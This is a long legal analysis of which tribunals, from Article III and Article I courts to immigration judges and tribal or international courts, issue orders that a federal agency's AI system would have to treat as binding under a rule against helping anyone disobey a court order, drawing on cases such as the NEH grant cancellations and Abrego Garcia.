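# Which Tribunals Count as Courts Whose Orders Bind Federal AI Systems

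## How a court order reaches a federal AI system

Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can sue in a United States court, and a judge who finds the decision unlawful can order the agency to stop, to undo what it has done, or to do something it has neglected. When an AI system does that part of the agency's work, the order applies to what the system does. One possible safeguard is a hard constraint, a rule that an AI system follows in every case without weighing it against other aims. Here the rule would be never to help anyone disobey a court order. Such a rule needs a definition of "court order", and American law has no single definition to copy.

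In this report, a "federal AI system" is any AI system that acts for a United States federal agency or carries out its decisions, and an "order" is a tribunal's command to do or not do something. Suppose a grant-making agency has decided to cancel several hundred grants, and its AI system is about to send the notices and free the money for other uses. Then a document headed "Order" arrives, with a case number and a signature. It names the agency as defendant and forbids it to give effect to the cancellations. An official tells the system to go ahead anyway, because the official believes the tribunal had no power over the case. The official may be right that the order has no force, but the system must act or hold back before anyone has settled that.

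### Whom the order binds

The document in the example is not addressed to the software and does not have to be. Orders of this kind are addressed to agencies and officers. In federal court, they are governed by Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which apply to non-criminal cases in federal trial courts. Under the rule, as it appears in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction or restraining order binds only those who "receive actual notice of it by personal service or otherwise". Among those with notice, the order binds the parties to the case, the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them.

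In a suit against an agency, the agency is normally a party, and the official giving instructions to the AI system is its officer or employee. The words "or otherwise" allow informal notice, such as an emailed copy or a telephone call from the Justice Department. The department's lawyers usually represent the agency and receive each order through the court's electronic filing system. The text does not settle whether an agency has notice when the only recipient so far is a program that nobody was watching. This question will seldom matter once lawyers are in the case, but it could matter for an hour or two on the night of an emergency order, because an automated system can do a great deal in that time.

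Rule 65(d)(1) requires every injunction to give its reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail without referring to the complaint or another document. If it is still unclear whom an injunction covers, a judge may clarify it. *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016) gives the traditional reason for doing so, which is to prevent "unwitting contempt". An agency whose AI system cannot tell whether an order covers a particular task can therefore ask the court to clarify the order.

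In the rule, "agents" has its legal meaning of people or organisations that act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Software companies use "AI agent" differently, for a program that plans and takes actions towards a goal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want government AI to refuse illegal instructions, but they accept that the law currently imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons.

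The agency must still obey the order when it acts through an AI system. An agency under an injunction against cancelling grants violates it whether it sends a cancellation by hand, by mail merge or through a language model, because in each case the agency sends it. The AI system is a means by which a bound party acts, whether or not a court would call the system an agent.

Contractors are a harder case because many AI systems run on the vendor's servers, and the vendor is not usually a party when someone sues the agency. The vendor may be in active concert with the agency if it knows of the order and keeps doing the forbidden work. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, the plaintiffs asked a judge to state in an injunction that it covered the defendants' service providers once they had notice. The judge struck that language because it added nothing for providers already in active concert with the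 defendants, and would have bound any others without a chance to be heard. The judge also warned readers to draw no inference from the deletion. Whether an order binds a vendor therefore depends on the facts. A hard constraint could avoid this difficulty if it depended only on whether the order binds the agency.

### Courts, commands and the power to give them

The federal courts have three main levels. District courts hear the evidence and decide first. Courts of appeals review those decisions for legal error, usually in panels of three judges, and the full court can rehear a case that a panel has decided. The Supreme Court is above them and chooses most of its own cases. Specialised federal courts include the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for money against the United States. Each state has a separate court system with roughly the same structure, and the U.S. Supreme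 Court can review the decisions of a state's highest court on federal law. A court's name does not always show its level, since New York's "Supreme Court" is a trial court.

An injunction is a court's command that a party do something or refrain from doing it. A preliminary injunction holds matters in place while the case continues, and a permanent one comes at the end. A temporary restraining order is an emergency order that a judge can grant within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. In federal court, an order granted before hearing the other side lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side consents to more time. A final judgment ends the case in the trial court. A declaratory judgment states the parties' legal rights but commands nothing. This matters for wording the constraint, because an agency that ignores a bare declaration has disobeyed no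 command, although the winning side can go back and ask for one.

Jurisdiction is a tribunal's legal power. Subject-matter jurisdiction is power over a kind of case, and the parties cannot create it by agreement. For example, a federal district court cannot grant a divorce even if both spouses want it to. Personal jurisdiction is power over a particular party, and a party who does not object in time loses the objection. Venue concerns which of the courts with power should hear the case, based on place, and a mistake about venue does not mean that the court lacked power. An official who says "that court had no jurisdiction" may mean any of these. The differences matter because some jurisdictional defects can make an order void, meaning it never had legal force.

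A valid order can also lose its force after the judge signs it. A stay suspends the order during review, and vacating the order ends its effect. Filing an appeal against an injunction does not itself suspend or end it. Disobeying an order is contempt of court. Courts use civil contempt to compel compliance or compensate the other side, and criminal contempt to punish.

An appeals court can vacate an injunction and then uphold it within a year. A district court blocked the Trump administration from freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants from the Environmental Protection Agency. In September 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, vacated the injunction. On August 4, 2026 the D.C. Circuit overturned its panel's decision and affirmed the district court, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*. That ruling may not last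 either, because the administration could quickly take the case to the Supreme Court, as Guillén and Chemnick (2026) pointed out in *Appeals court upholds injunction blocking EPA from axing $20B in climate grants*. An appeals court's decision ordinarily takes effect when the court issues its mandate, the formal notice to the court below, which can be weeks after the opinion. An AI system that stopped following an injunction as soon as it read the word "vacated" in an opinion could therefore be acting too early.

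### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

AI-assisted federal action has already come before a court, in a case close to the example above. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds humanities scholarship. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh ran the process. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the president had created that year to cut spending. NEH staff had already rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). To find more grants to cancel among those marked "N/A", Fox put their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the same question each time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its reply with yes or no and stay under 120 characters, but he did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered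 yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building and waste codes, and added the tag "#DEI".

Fox copied the replies into the spreadsheets that produced the final list. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, objected to some of the cancellations, though he did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. DOGE rejected his objections, then sent the letters under his name.

Grantees and scholarly associations sued over the cancelled NEH grants. Colleen McMahon, a federal district judge in Manhattan, granted a preliminary injunction in July 2025 and gave final judgment on May 7, 2026. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. The judgment declares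 the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect. It also permanently forbids the government, "along with its officers, agents, servants, employees", and everyone acting in concert with them, from enforcing the cancellations or giving them any effect. The government must rescind the notices and may not use the cancellations as a basis for moving the money elsewhere, but the injunction does not require it to pay the grants immediately. An AI system that handled NEH's grant accounts would need to apply each of these terms correctly.

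McMahon also wrote that the government could not treat AI output as the act of "some independent, intervening actor", and that once officials adopted ChatGPT's classifications, those classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, takes the central lesson to be that language models are tools, which an agency can use well or badly. The ruling does not go quite far enough to support a hard constraint. McMahon was deciding who was responsible for discrimination, and the chatbot had only sorted grants, while people sent the letters. No one asked her whether an agency is in contempt when its software carries on after an injunction. Still, if an agency is responsible for a machine's output when the machine helps to make a decision, it is hard to see why it would not be responsible when the machine carries one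 out.

The government's threshold defence, which the official in the example also relies on, was that McMahon had no subject-matter jurisdiction. It argued that a grant is a kind of contract and that the Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. Two emergency orders that the Supreme Court issued in 2025 gave this argument some support. In one of them, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote and concluded that a district court probably could not hear challenges to grant terminations but could probably hear a challenge to the agency guidance behind them.

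McMahon read those orders narrowly. The grantees' claims rested on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, not on any contract, and they sought no damages. She added that the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear First Amendment claims or grant the relief they wanted, so the government's reading would leave them with no court. Her answer seems to me too strong to dismiss, but the government's position also had some support. One group of plaintiffs conceded that recent Supreme Court orders appeared to foreclose its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency action, and McMahon left those claims undecided.

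The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on July 6, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, with a docket updated to August 27, 2026, lists the case as ongoing, and its summary mentions no stay of the injunction. On August 5, McMahon ordered that 2.5 percent of the grant money be held in reserve for possible lawyers' fees. The scholarly associations have separately appealed over closed NEH offices and programmes, and ACLS (2026), the lead plaintiff, expected the Second Circuit to hear that appeal on May 29. In October 2026, government lawyers also made the jurisdictional argument central to their appeal over Harvard's cancelled funding, as Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reported.

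### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose NEH had been using an AI system to run its grants on the day after McMahon's judgment, and an official had told the system that she lacked jurisdiction. If the system had accepted this and moved the money, and the Second Circuit later upheld her judgment, the system would have helped NEH disregard a court that had authority over it, and the money might not be recoverable.

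The opposite error is to obey a body with no authority. A system that halts for any document headed "Order" lets anyone who can produce one stop a federal programme, whether a tribunal acting outside its field, a state judge with no power over federal officers, or a forger. A wrongful halt harms the people who depend on the programme, and even a few weeks' delay in a benefit payment can cause hardship.

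A definition that prevents more of one of these errors will tend to allow more of the other. The system also cannot leave the matter to its agency, because the agency has the most to gain from a finding that an order does not count. The definition has to rely on the document and on facts that the system can check, and the system must be able to use it to answer three questions. Is the issuer a court? Does this order bind, given the issuer's powers and anything other courts have since done to it? Does it bind a federal agency?

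## What makes a body a court

At least five features can distinguish a court from other bodies that hear disputes: a statute calls it a court, its judges have permanent tenure and protected pay, executive officials cannot revise its judgments, it can punish contempt, and the President cannot remove its members. The Manhattan court that ruled on the NEH grants has all five. Some federal courts have only three or four, and several of those exist mainly to hear cases against federal agencies.

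Permanent tenure comes from Article III of the Constitution, which gives "the judicial Power of the United States" to the Supreme Court and any lower courts Congress creates. Judges of these Article III courts hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means until they die, leave or are convicted in an impeachment trial, and Congress cannot cut their pay. Congress has also created courts under its other powers, such as its power to tax, and their judges serve fixed terms. Lawyers call these courts Article I courts or legislative courts.

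Congress cannot send every case to an Article I court. Article III judges must hear private lawsuits of the kind that English common-law courts heard in 1789, if those lawsuits fall within federal jurisdiction. Article I courts can hear disputes over "public rights", a loosely defined group that includes disputes over federal taxes not yet collected. The reasoning is that the government could have settled these disputes by administrative decision, without a judge, so giving them to a judge with a fixed term takes no power from the judiciary.

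### Where each test draws the line

A body's name is the easiest feature for software to check, but Congress can change it without changing anything else. In 1924, Congress created the Board of Tax Appeals, an independent executive agency, to hear taxpayers' disputes with the government. Srinivasan (2014) recounted in *Kuretski v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue Service* that Congress renamed the board "The Tax Court of the United States" in 1942 and called its members judges, but otherwise left its governing provisions intact. A system that identified courts by name would have ignored the board's orders in 1941 but followed orders from the same people in 1943. If it took the name from a letterhead rather than a statute, it would also follow orders from immigration courts, which are part of the Justice Department.

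Congress has already written a definition based on permanent tenure. Title 28 of the U.S. Code, which governs the federal judiciary, uses "court of the United States" for the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, the ordinary district courts, the Court of International Trade, and any other court whose judges hold office during good behaviour. This definition would be simple to copy, but it leaves out the Court of Federal Claims, where the government wanted the NEH grantees to sue. It also leaves out the federal district courts in Guam, the U.S. Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands, whose judges serve ten-year terms but do the same work as other district judges. Title 18, the criminal code, expressly includes those three courts in its definition of the same phrase.

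In 1792, Congress asked the federal circuit courts to decide which wounded veterans of the Revolutionary War deserved pensions, and it let the Secretary of War withhold a pension if he suspected fraud or a mistake. Judges in three circuits objected that an executive officer could not review a court's judgment. The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Hayburn's Case*, named after a veteran whose petition the Pennsylvania judges had refused to hear. Congress changed the statute before the justices ruled, so the principle comes from the circuit judges' letters, which later courts treated as authoritative. The New York judges had agreed to hear the claims as "commissioners" and not as a court, so they, at least, thought that judges could do this work without acting as a court.

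In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court applied to Congress the principle that only higher courts may revise a final judgment. It struck down a statute that required federal courts to reopen securities-fraud suits they had finally dismissed. An injunction is less secure because it governs future conduct, and Congress can change the law on which it is based. Even then, an agency bound by the injunction ordinarily has to ask the court to lift it.

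A single clause can decide whether a body passes this test. An 1863 statute let the Court of Claims, an ancestor of the Court of Federal Claims, give judgment against the government, but barred payment until the Treasury Secretary had included the sum in a request to Congress. Because of this clause, the Supreme Court refused in 1865 to hear appeals from the Court of Claims. Congress repealed the clause in 1866, and the Supreme Court then accepted the appeals.

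When Congress gives a body the power to punish contempt, it shows that it expects people to obey that body's orders without another court having to enforce them. But the House of Representatives can also punish contempt, and it is not a court. A magistrate judge, who handles part of a district court's work, has only a limited contempt power and must refer many cases of disobedience to a district judge.

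Requiring that judges be free from presidential removal gives the oddest results, because it separates two courts that are otherwise much alike. Presidents appoint the judges of both the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims to 15-year terms, and both courts can fine or imprison people who disobey their orders. But the President can remove a Tax Court judge for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", while only the Federal Circuit, an Article III appeals court, can remove a judge of the Court of Federal Claims. The test would also exclude the territorial courts, which were courts even though presidents could remove their judges. Srinivasan cited an 1891 ruling that upheld President Cleveland's suspension of a judge in Alaska.

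### The federal courts compared

The table gives the statutory terms for each court. "For cause" means only on grounds the statute lists, and "yes" under contempt means the court can fine or imprison someone for disobeying its order.

| Court or judge | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove | Contempt power | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District courts and courts of appeals | President, with Senate consent | Good behaviour | Congress, by impeachment | Yes | None |
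| Court of International Trade | President, with Senate consent | Good behaviour | Congress, by impeachment | Yes, as a district court | None |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Chief Justice, from sitting district judges | Up to 7 years on this court; good behaviour as judges | Congress, by impeachment | Yes | None |
| Magistrate judges | District judges | 8 years full-time, 4 part-time | District judges, for cause | Limited | Name, tenure, contempt in part |
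| Bankruptcy judges | Courts of appeals | 14 years | Council of judges in the circuit, for cause | Civil; courts disagree about criminal | Tenure, contempt in part |
| Court of Federal Claims | President, with Senate consent | 15 years | Federal Circuit, for cause | Yes | Tenure |
| Tax Court | President, with Senate consent | 15 years | President, for cause | Yes | Tenure, removal |
| Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | President, with Senate consent | 15 years | President, for cause | Yes | Tenure, removal |
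| Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces | President, with Senate consent | 15 years | President, for cause | Yes, up to 30 days and $1,000 | Tenure, removal |
| Local courts of the District of Columbia | President, from a commission's three names, with Senate consent | 15 years | A District judicial commission, for cause | Yes | Tenure |
| District courts of Guam, the Virgin Islands and the Northern Marianas | President, with Senate consent | 10 years | President, for cause | Yes | Tenure, removal |

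The Court of International Trade hears disputes over customs and tariffs. In May 2025 it ordered the government to stop collecting many of President Trump's new tariffs, but the Federal Circuit soon stayed the order. A customs agency's AI system that had only "district courts" on its list would have missed the trade court's order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on applications for national-security surveillance, meets every test, but most of its orders are secret, so a system could not find them on a public docket.

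A magistrate judge fails the name test because the law treats the judge as an officer of the district court. A magistrate judge's order to hand over documents therefore carries the district court's authority. However, a magistrate judge can grant an injunction only if the parties have agreed to have that judge decide the case. Bankruptcy judges likewise make up a unit of the district court. For both kinds of judge, it makes sense to list the district court and note what each may do in its name.

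Limiting the constraint to Article III courts would matter a great deal in practice, because an AI system could then help officials defy the Article I courts. The Court of Federal Claims can stop an agency from awarding a contract. The Tax Court can forbid the Internal Revenue Service to collect a disputed tax while a taxpayer's timely case is pending. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims can order the Department of Veterans Affairs to act on a claim that it has unlawfully delayed. Congress set up these courts to check contracting, tax collection and benefit claims, which are high-volume paperwork that agencies are likely to give to AI systems.

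The local courts of the District of Columbia are harder to classify. Congress created them, and the President appoints their judges, but they hear ordinary local cases as a state's courts do. An order from one of these courts to a federal officer raises much the same questions as an order from a state court.

### The Tax Court

Courts and scholars have argued for decades about where the Tax Court belongs in the federal government. In 1969 Congress stopped calling it an executive agency and declared it a court "under article I of the Constitution". The Supreme Court considered its status in *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), a case about appointments. The Constitution lets Congress authorize the President, "the Courts of Law" or "the Heads of Departments" to appoint lesser officers. Congress had let the Tax Court's chief judge appoint special trial judges, and some taxpayers argued that the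 chief judge didn't fit any of those three categories.

All nine justices rejected the challenge, but they split five to four on the reason. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that the Tax Court was one of the "Courts of Law" because it only decided cases, its role was much like a district court's, and its decisions were appealed in the same way. Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, thought "Courts of Law" meant only Article III courts. He argued that many executive agencies also decided cases by applying law to facts, so judging did not make the Tax Court part of the judiciary. He would have treated the Tax Court as a department and its chief judge as the department's head.

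Scalia's account fits the constitutional structure better, but Blackmun's majority opinion is more useful for deciding whose orders the IRS must obey. The majority looked at what the Tax Court does and who reviews it, and those facts determine whether an official can overrule it. But the majority's reasoning made it hard to explain why the President may remove Tax Court judges if they exercise judicial power. Samahon, a law professor, criticised the majority's "myopic focus on appointments" for leaving that question largely unaddressed, and later argued the issue in court for Peter and Kathleen Kuretski.

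The Kuretskis owed more than $22,000 in income tax for 2007, and the IRS proposed to seize and sell their home. After losing in the Tax Court, they argued that its judge might have favoured the IRS because the President could remove him. A unanimous D.C. Circuit panel rejected this argument in 2014. Srinivasan wrote that the Tax Court was still part of the executive branch, so a president who removed one of its judges would not be interfering with another branch. The 1969 law had not made it an Article III court, and its basis in Article I did not make it part of the legislature, since the Postal Service and the Patent Office also rest on Article I powers. *Freytag* had said that the Tax Court used "judicial power", but Srinivasan read the phrase broadly enough to cover territorial courts, whose judges presidents could remove. *Freytag* had also called the court independent of the executive,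 but he took this to describe how the court works, not which branch it belongs to.

The ruling that the Tax Court belongs to the executive branch creates a problem for similar courts. If the Court of Federal Claims is executive too, appeals judges from a different branch can remove its members. In *Interbranch Removal and the Court of Federal Claims*, Flynn accepted the holding about the Tax Court and explored the dangers that follow from it.

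Congress responded in December 2015 by amending the tax code, Title 26 of the U.S. Code, to state that the Tax Court is independent of the executive branch and is not one of its agencies. In *Battat v. Commissioner* (2017), the Tax Court attributed the change to concerns about *Kuretski*. It held that it was outside the executive branch, that the President could still remove its judges for cause, and that it did not need to decide which branch, if any, it belonged to. The court describes itself on its website as "a court of law with nationwide jurisdiction". A statute cannot settle which constitutional power a body uses, so the D.C. Circuit could still hold to its view in *Kuretski*.

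The IRS can obey the Tax Court without knowing which branch of government the court belongs to. In Kuretski v. Commissioner, Judge Srinivasan placed the court in the executive branch and then affirmed its decision against the Kuretskis as that of a competent tribunal. Neither the IRS nor the Treasury Secretary can revise that decision. The government has to appeal, just as a taxpayer does.

That could change if the law on removal does. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The majority expressly left open whether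 judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims can keep their protection. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why they would be different, given the majority's view that judging inside the executive branch is an exercise of executive power. *SCOTUS rejects Trump-fired board member claiming judge-like 'protections' for 'unpopular' moves* (Naham, 2026) reported that in October the Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed labor board member who claimed protection like a judge's. The Court gave no reasons, so its refusal is little guide to how it would rule on the Tax Court.

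If the President won the power to dismiss Tax Court judges at will, an official would still be wrong to tell an AI system that a Tax Court order is only an instruction from one of the President's subordinates, which the others may countermand. Dismissing a judge does not reverse the judge's orders. The threat of dismissal could still affect what the next judge is willing to order. That is a good reason to worry about the court's fairness, but not to let the IRS ignore its orders.

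### Military and bankruptcy judges

In *Ortiz v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court accepted that a body can be both executive and judicial. An airman convicted by court-martial had objected that one of the military judges who heard his first appeal also sat on another military tribunal. After he lost in the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, a law professor, Aditya Bamzai, argued in a brief that the Supreme Court could not hear the case because the justices can review only the exercise of judicial power, and that court was part of the executive.

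Justice Kagan, writing for seven justices, disagreed. She pointed out that military courts decide criminal cases under procedures much like those of civilian courts, issue judgments with the same binding effect, and are older than the Constitution. The Supreme Court had also long reviewed territorial and District of Columbia courts whose judges lacked Article III status. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that executive officers cannot exercise judicial power, however court-like their work is. Kagan's opinion relied heavily on the history of courts-martial and did not extend its reasoning to agencies in general, so *Ortiz* does not make every executive tribunal a court. Military judgments also remain subject to executive revision in one respect, because a death sentence cannot be carried out until the President approves it.

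Bankruptcy judges are the opposite case because they work inside the judiciary but lack some of its power. *Stern v. Marshall* (2011) arose from the bankruptcy of Vickie Lynn Marshall, better known as Anna Nicole Smith. Her late husband's son filed a defamation claim in the bankruptcy, and she counterclaimed that he had wrongly interfered with a gift she expected from his father. The bankruptcy judge awarded her more than $400 million. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Congress had authorised the judge to enter that judgment but that the Constitution did not allow it. Her claim was an ordinary private lawsuit under state law, so it needed an Article III judge. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, Congress could take judicial power away from the judiciary by giving it to people without judicial independence.

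The defect in *Stern* concerned who could enter final judgment, and the Court said it was not a defect in subject-matter jurisdiction. In 2015 the Court added that the parties can consent to a bankruptcy judge's final decision on such a claim. So an agency cannot disregard an order merely because a bankruptcy judge signed it. Identifying a *Stern* problem requires looking at the claim and at what the parties agreed to, not only at the kind of court.

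### Tribal, foreign and international courts

Many tribal courts have judges, published rules and power to punish contempt, so they look like courts on almost any functional test. Native American tribes governed themselves before the United States existed, and their courts do not depend on Congress for their basic authority. But they usually lack power over federal agencies. The United States cannot be sued unless Congress consents, and in *United States v. Yakima Tribal Court* (1986) a federal appeals court held that this immunity protected federal officials from a tribal court when they acted within their authority. Congress has made some exceptions. The Indian Child Welfare Act, for instance, requires the United States to give full faith and credit to tribal court rulings in custody proceedings about Native American children.

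A foreign court's judgment has no force of its own inside the United States. Someone who wants to use it there generally has to ask an American court to recognise it. The federal government does appear in foreign courts, often in disputes over embassy staff, and may decide to pay what they award. But under federal child support law, agencies must honour wage-withholding orders from the courts of certain countries if an agreement with the United States requires it. A rule excluding all foreign courts would therefore be wrong for a payroll system.

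*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that an international judgment can bind the United States without binding its courts. Texas sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder after police failed to tell him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans in his position and had to reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three.

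Everyone agreed that international law required the United States to comply with the judgment, but they disputed whether it was also enforceable as domestic law. Chief Justice Roberts read the relevant treaties as promises between governments, which Congress would have to carry out by statute. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the remedy for a breach is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The President could not make the judgment binding domestically without a statute, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Justice Breyer had argued in dissent that the treaties were enforceable in American courts without further legislation.

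The President can direct federal agencies to comply with an international judgment where existing law permits. An AI system should follow that direction as it would any other lawful instruction. If the President withdraws the direction, the United States may break its commitments to other countries, but no one is disobeying an enforceable court order.

Congress can also give an international body's decision legal force in the United States without making the body a court. In disputes over certain import duties on Canadian and Mexican goods, a panel drawn from the two countries concerned can review an American agency's decision. If the panel sends the decision back, a federal statute requires the agency to act consistently with the panel's ruling. An AI system that prepares duty calculations would have to follow that ruling, but the obligation comes from the statute.

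### Which tests survive

Any federal body whose judges have Article III tenure is a court. This test is worth keeping as a shortcut because the list of such bodies is short and rarely changes. But tenure cannot be a requirement, since that would exclude the Article I courts that agencies deal with most.

For the rest, the best test is whether an executive official can revise the judgment. If the law allows this, an official who overrides the decision may be acting lawfully; otherwise, the override is disobedience. Contempt power is a useful second requirement because it shows that Congress meant the body's orders to bind without further enforcement by another court. It is not enough alone. Congress has authorised immigration judges to impose money penalties for contempt, yet the Attorney General can overrule their decisions. Every Article I and territorial court in the table meets both requirements.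 Magistrate and bankruptcy judges count as part of their district courts.

Neither a body's name nor the President's power to remove its members should determine whether it is a court. Congress can quickly change the name, and the law on removal may soon change for reasons unrelated to whether an agency must obey the body's orders.

A person can apply the resulting definition by reading statutes, but an AI system probably should not apply it by itself in the middle of a task. Statutes also change. Samuel Estreicher's essay *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) considers how such tribunals might keep their independence. Estreicher, a law professor who filed a brief on the dismissed commissioner's side in *Slaughter*, thinks the legally safest course is to make their decisions advisory unless the parties accept them or a court hears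 the matter afresh. If Congress did that to the Tax Court, it would still be called a court and its judges might be safer from the President, but its rulings would no longer bind the IRS on their own.

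## Immigration courts, administrative law judges and other executive tribunals

Far more people take disputes with the federal government to agency officials than to courts. Immigration judges decide whether people may stay in the country, and administrative law judges decide who gets disability benefits. Both hold hearings, take evidence and issue written orders. Their tribunals fail the tests for a court, mainly because higher executive branch officials can revise their decisions. But agencies have to follow many of those decisions, so an AI system that obeyed only courts could help an agency ignore decisions that bind it.

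### Statutes, regulations and instructions

An executive tribunal's decision can bind an agency because a statute makes it final, because the agency's own regulations require the agency to follow it, or because a superior has told the staff to follow it. An official can withdraw an instruction by email. To change a regulation, the agency must issue another one, often after publishing a draft for public comment, and to change a statute, Congress must pass a new law.

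A statute can make an executive tribunal's decision binding on an agency, as the Contract Disputes Act does. Under the Act, a contractor can take a claim to a board of contract appeals, whose members are executive officials. The agency head cannot overrule the board, and its decision is final unless one side appeals to the Federal Circuit within 120 days. The agency may appeal only if the Attorney General approves.

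The duty to follow regulations comes from *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, an Italian-born man facing deportation, had asked the government to suspend it. The Attorney General had delegated his discretion to do so, by regulation, to the Board of Immigration Appeals, a body inside the Justice Department. Accardi alleged that before the Board ruled, the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to be deported, with Accardi's name on it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Accardi deserved a chance to prove this. The Attorney General could have amended the regulation and taken the decision back, but while the regulation stood he could not dictate what the Board decided. Accardi eventually lost because a trial judge found that the Board's members had used their own judgment.

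Twenty years later the Court relied on *Accardi* against President Nixon, who argued that his dispute with a special prosecutor over the White House tapes was an internal executive matter. The Attorney General had given the prosecutor independence by regulation, and the Court held that this regulation bound the executive while it remained in force. Courts do not enforce every internal procedure this way, but they are more willing to enforce one that protects the person affected than one that only keeps the office running smoothly.

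The table sets out why some tribunals' decisions bind the agency and who can change them without going to court.

| Tribunal | What it decides | Why the agency must follow it | Who in the executive can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration judges | Deportation, asylum, release on bond | Regulations and, for some findings, a statute | Board of Immigration Appeals, Attorney General |
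| Board of Immigration Appeals | Appeals from immigration judges | Mainly regulations | Attorney General |
| Social Security administrative law judges | Benefit claims | Statute and regulations | The agency's Appeals Council |
| Patent Trial and Appeal Board | Whether patents are valid | Statute | Director of the Patent Office |
| Boards of contract appeals | Claims under federal contracts | Statute | No one outside the board |
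| Merit Systems Protection Board | Dismissals of federal employees | Statute | No one outside the board |

### Immigration courts

Under 8 U.S.C. 1101(b)(4), an immigration judge is a lawyer whom the Attorney General appoints and supervises. There are more than 600 of them in 73 immigration courts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Office of the Chief Immigration Judge*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, is part of a different department, Homeland Security. In issuing an order, an immigration judge is therefore usually informing Homeland Security of a decision by the Justice Department.

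The regulations require immigration judges to use independent judgment, but also to follow the Board of Immigration Appeals' published precedents, which bind Homeland Security's staff too. Under 8 C.F.R. 1003.1(h), the Attorney General can take a case from the Board and decide it personally. Attorneys general have used this power to reverse one another. In 2018 Jeff Sessions made it much harder for victims of domestic violence to get asylum, in 2021 Merrick Garland withdrew that ruling, and in 2025 Pam Bondi restored it. The regulation authorised each change, so an AI system that kept following the earlier precedent would have been resisting a lawful decision.

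Under 8 C.F.R. 1003.19(i)(2), the Department of Homeland Security can also suspend some of an immigration judge's release orders on its own by filing a form within one business day. It can do this if it had decided to hold the person without bond or had set bond at $10,000 or more. The stay usually lapses 90 days after the department files its appeal. In 2025 several federal district judges held that such detentions violated due process. A party can't suspend an injunction by filing a similar form, so an AI system that applied a rule written for court orders would misinterpret many release orders.

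In 1996 Congress gave immigration judges contempt power, but only "under regulations prescribed by the Attorney General", and as late as 2025 no Attorney General had issued any. Immigration judges therefore cannot penalize ICE for ignoring their orders, and the person affected has to go to a federal court.

### Kilmar Abrego Garcia

In October 2019 an immigration judge found that a gang in El Salvador was likely to persecute Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who had left the country as a teenager and settled in Maryland. The judge granted him "withholding of removal", which bars deportation to a particular country, and ICE did not appeal. Under 8 U.S.C. 1231(b)(3), the government may not send a person to a country where it has decided he would face this kind of persecution, so the judge's finding triggered a statutory ban. ICE could still have asked an immigration judge to reopen the case or looked for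 another country to take him.

On March 15, 2025, ICE flew Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, which put him in a prison for terrorism suspects. Robert Cerna, an ICE official, said in a sworn statement that Abrego Garcia was an alternate on the flight list and moved up as other names came off. Cerna said ICE knew about the 2019 order, but the list did not show that the order barred his removal to El Salvador. He called the removal an administrative error.

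An agency might well have an AI system compile such a list from several databases. A constraint limited to courts would not have stopped the system from adding Abrego Garcia, because no court had yet issued an order about his removal. A constraint that covered immigration judges could have stopped it, but only if the system had checked each name against the immigration courts' records. If the system had been given only the flight list, it would have made the same mistake as the officials.

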